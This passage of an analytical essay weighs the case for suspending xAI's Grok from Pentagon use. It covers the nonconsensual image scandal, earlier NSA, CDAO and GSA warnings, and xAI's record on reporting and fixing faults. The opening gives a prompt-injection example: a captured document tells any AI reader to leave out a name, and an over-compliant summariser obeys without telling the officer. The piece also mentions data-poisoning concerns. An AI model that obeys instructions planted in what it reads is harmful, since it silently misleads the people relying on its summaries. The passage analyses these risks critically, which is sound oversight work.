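But a model that obeys too easily may also obey the wrong person. For example, a captured document might contain an instruction for any AI reading it to leave out a certain name. If Grok were summarising the document and were too compliant, it might omit the name, and the officer reading the summary would never know. Branch recalls in *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment* that after the Hitler comments in 2025, Musk admitted Grok was "too compliant to user prompts".

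It is less clear that the January images came from this weakness, because xAI had deliberately relaxed its rules on sexual content. When it finally filtered pictures on X, the share showing people in minimal clothing dropped sharply, so the company could evidently restrain Grok when it wanted to. The scandal is therefore better evidence of xAI's priorities than of its technical ability, and xAI might well give a customer as important as the Pentagon safeguards that it did not give women on X.

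The Pentagon would first have to know which safeguards to ask for. It can test only a small part of what a model might do, so it depends on the supplier to look for faults, report them honestly and fix them quickly. xAI had done badly at this. Despite warnings from X's own safety staff and public complaints in 2025, it did not act effectively until January 2026, and even then it left most of the problem in Grok's app unsolved.

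Branch makes a similar point about Musk's claim that the company fixes such bugs immediately. He argues that if xAI had not fixed the problem, its assurances are worthless, and if it had fixed only part of it, its standards are too low for government work. The second argument is more convincing. X had promised to restrict the Grok account but not the separate app, so the company roughly kept its word, but its promise was too narrow.

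He is less persuasive when he answers the objection that all language models have flaws. "Governance is not comparative in that sense," he writes, but the Pentagon has to compare suppliers to choose between them, and none of them is perfect. He also describes all three million images in the CCDH's estimate as nonconsensual, which the CCDH could not have known.

Grok's rivals did better in Reuters' tests and, reportedly, in the NSA's review. Gregory Allen, who used to work on the Pentagon's AI strategy, told The Wall Street Journal that he did not consider Grok and Claude "peers in performance" across everything the department needs.

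The case for caution also did not depend on the images, because at least two of the warnings came about a year or more earlier.

| Warning | Who received it | What followed | Independent of the January images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CDAO declines to use Grok, by January 2025 | Not known | The CDAO signs a contract with xAI in July 2025 | Yes |
| The NSA finds particular security concerns, November 2024 | Parts of the Pentagon | Some offices avoid Grok, but the Pentagon later allows it on classified systems | Yes |
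| A GSA team reports "unsafe compliance" | Senior GSA officials | Grok stays on sale but off USAi | Partly; the GSA was keeping Grok off USAi before January |
| Forst warns about Grok's safety | The White House | Wiles calls an xAI executive | Unclear |
| Johnson's team writes memos | Senior Pentagon officials | No known change; Johnson leaves | Unclear |

The last three warnings have no public dates, so the scandal may have influenced them. The concerns about data poisoning and untraceable training data are unrelated to the deepfakes. Branch notes that Grok's image generator was already producing explicit nonconsensual pictures in August 2024. Even the earliest reviewers could therefore have known about that problem, but the newspaper's sources did not list it among the concerns.

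Together with the earlier warnings, the images were a strong reason to test Grok again before expanding its use, though on their own they were a poor reason to ban it from the military permanently. The Pentagon could have spent seven months on a review without delaying Grok's launch on GenAI.mil, which did not happen until 31 August. A pause on classified systems would have been more disruptive, because Hegseth needed an alternative to Claude in February.

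The Pentagon may have tested Grok thoroughly during those months. It has published no results.
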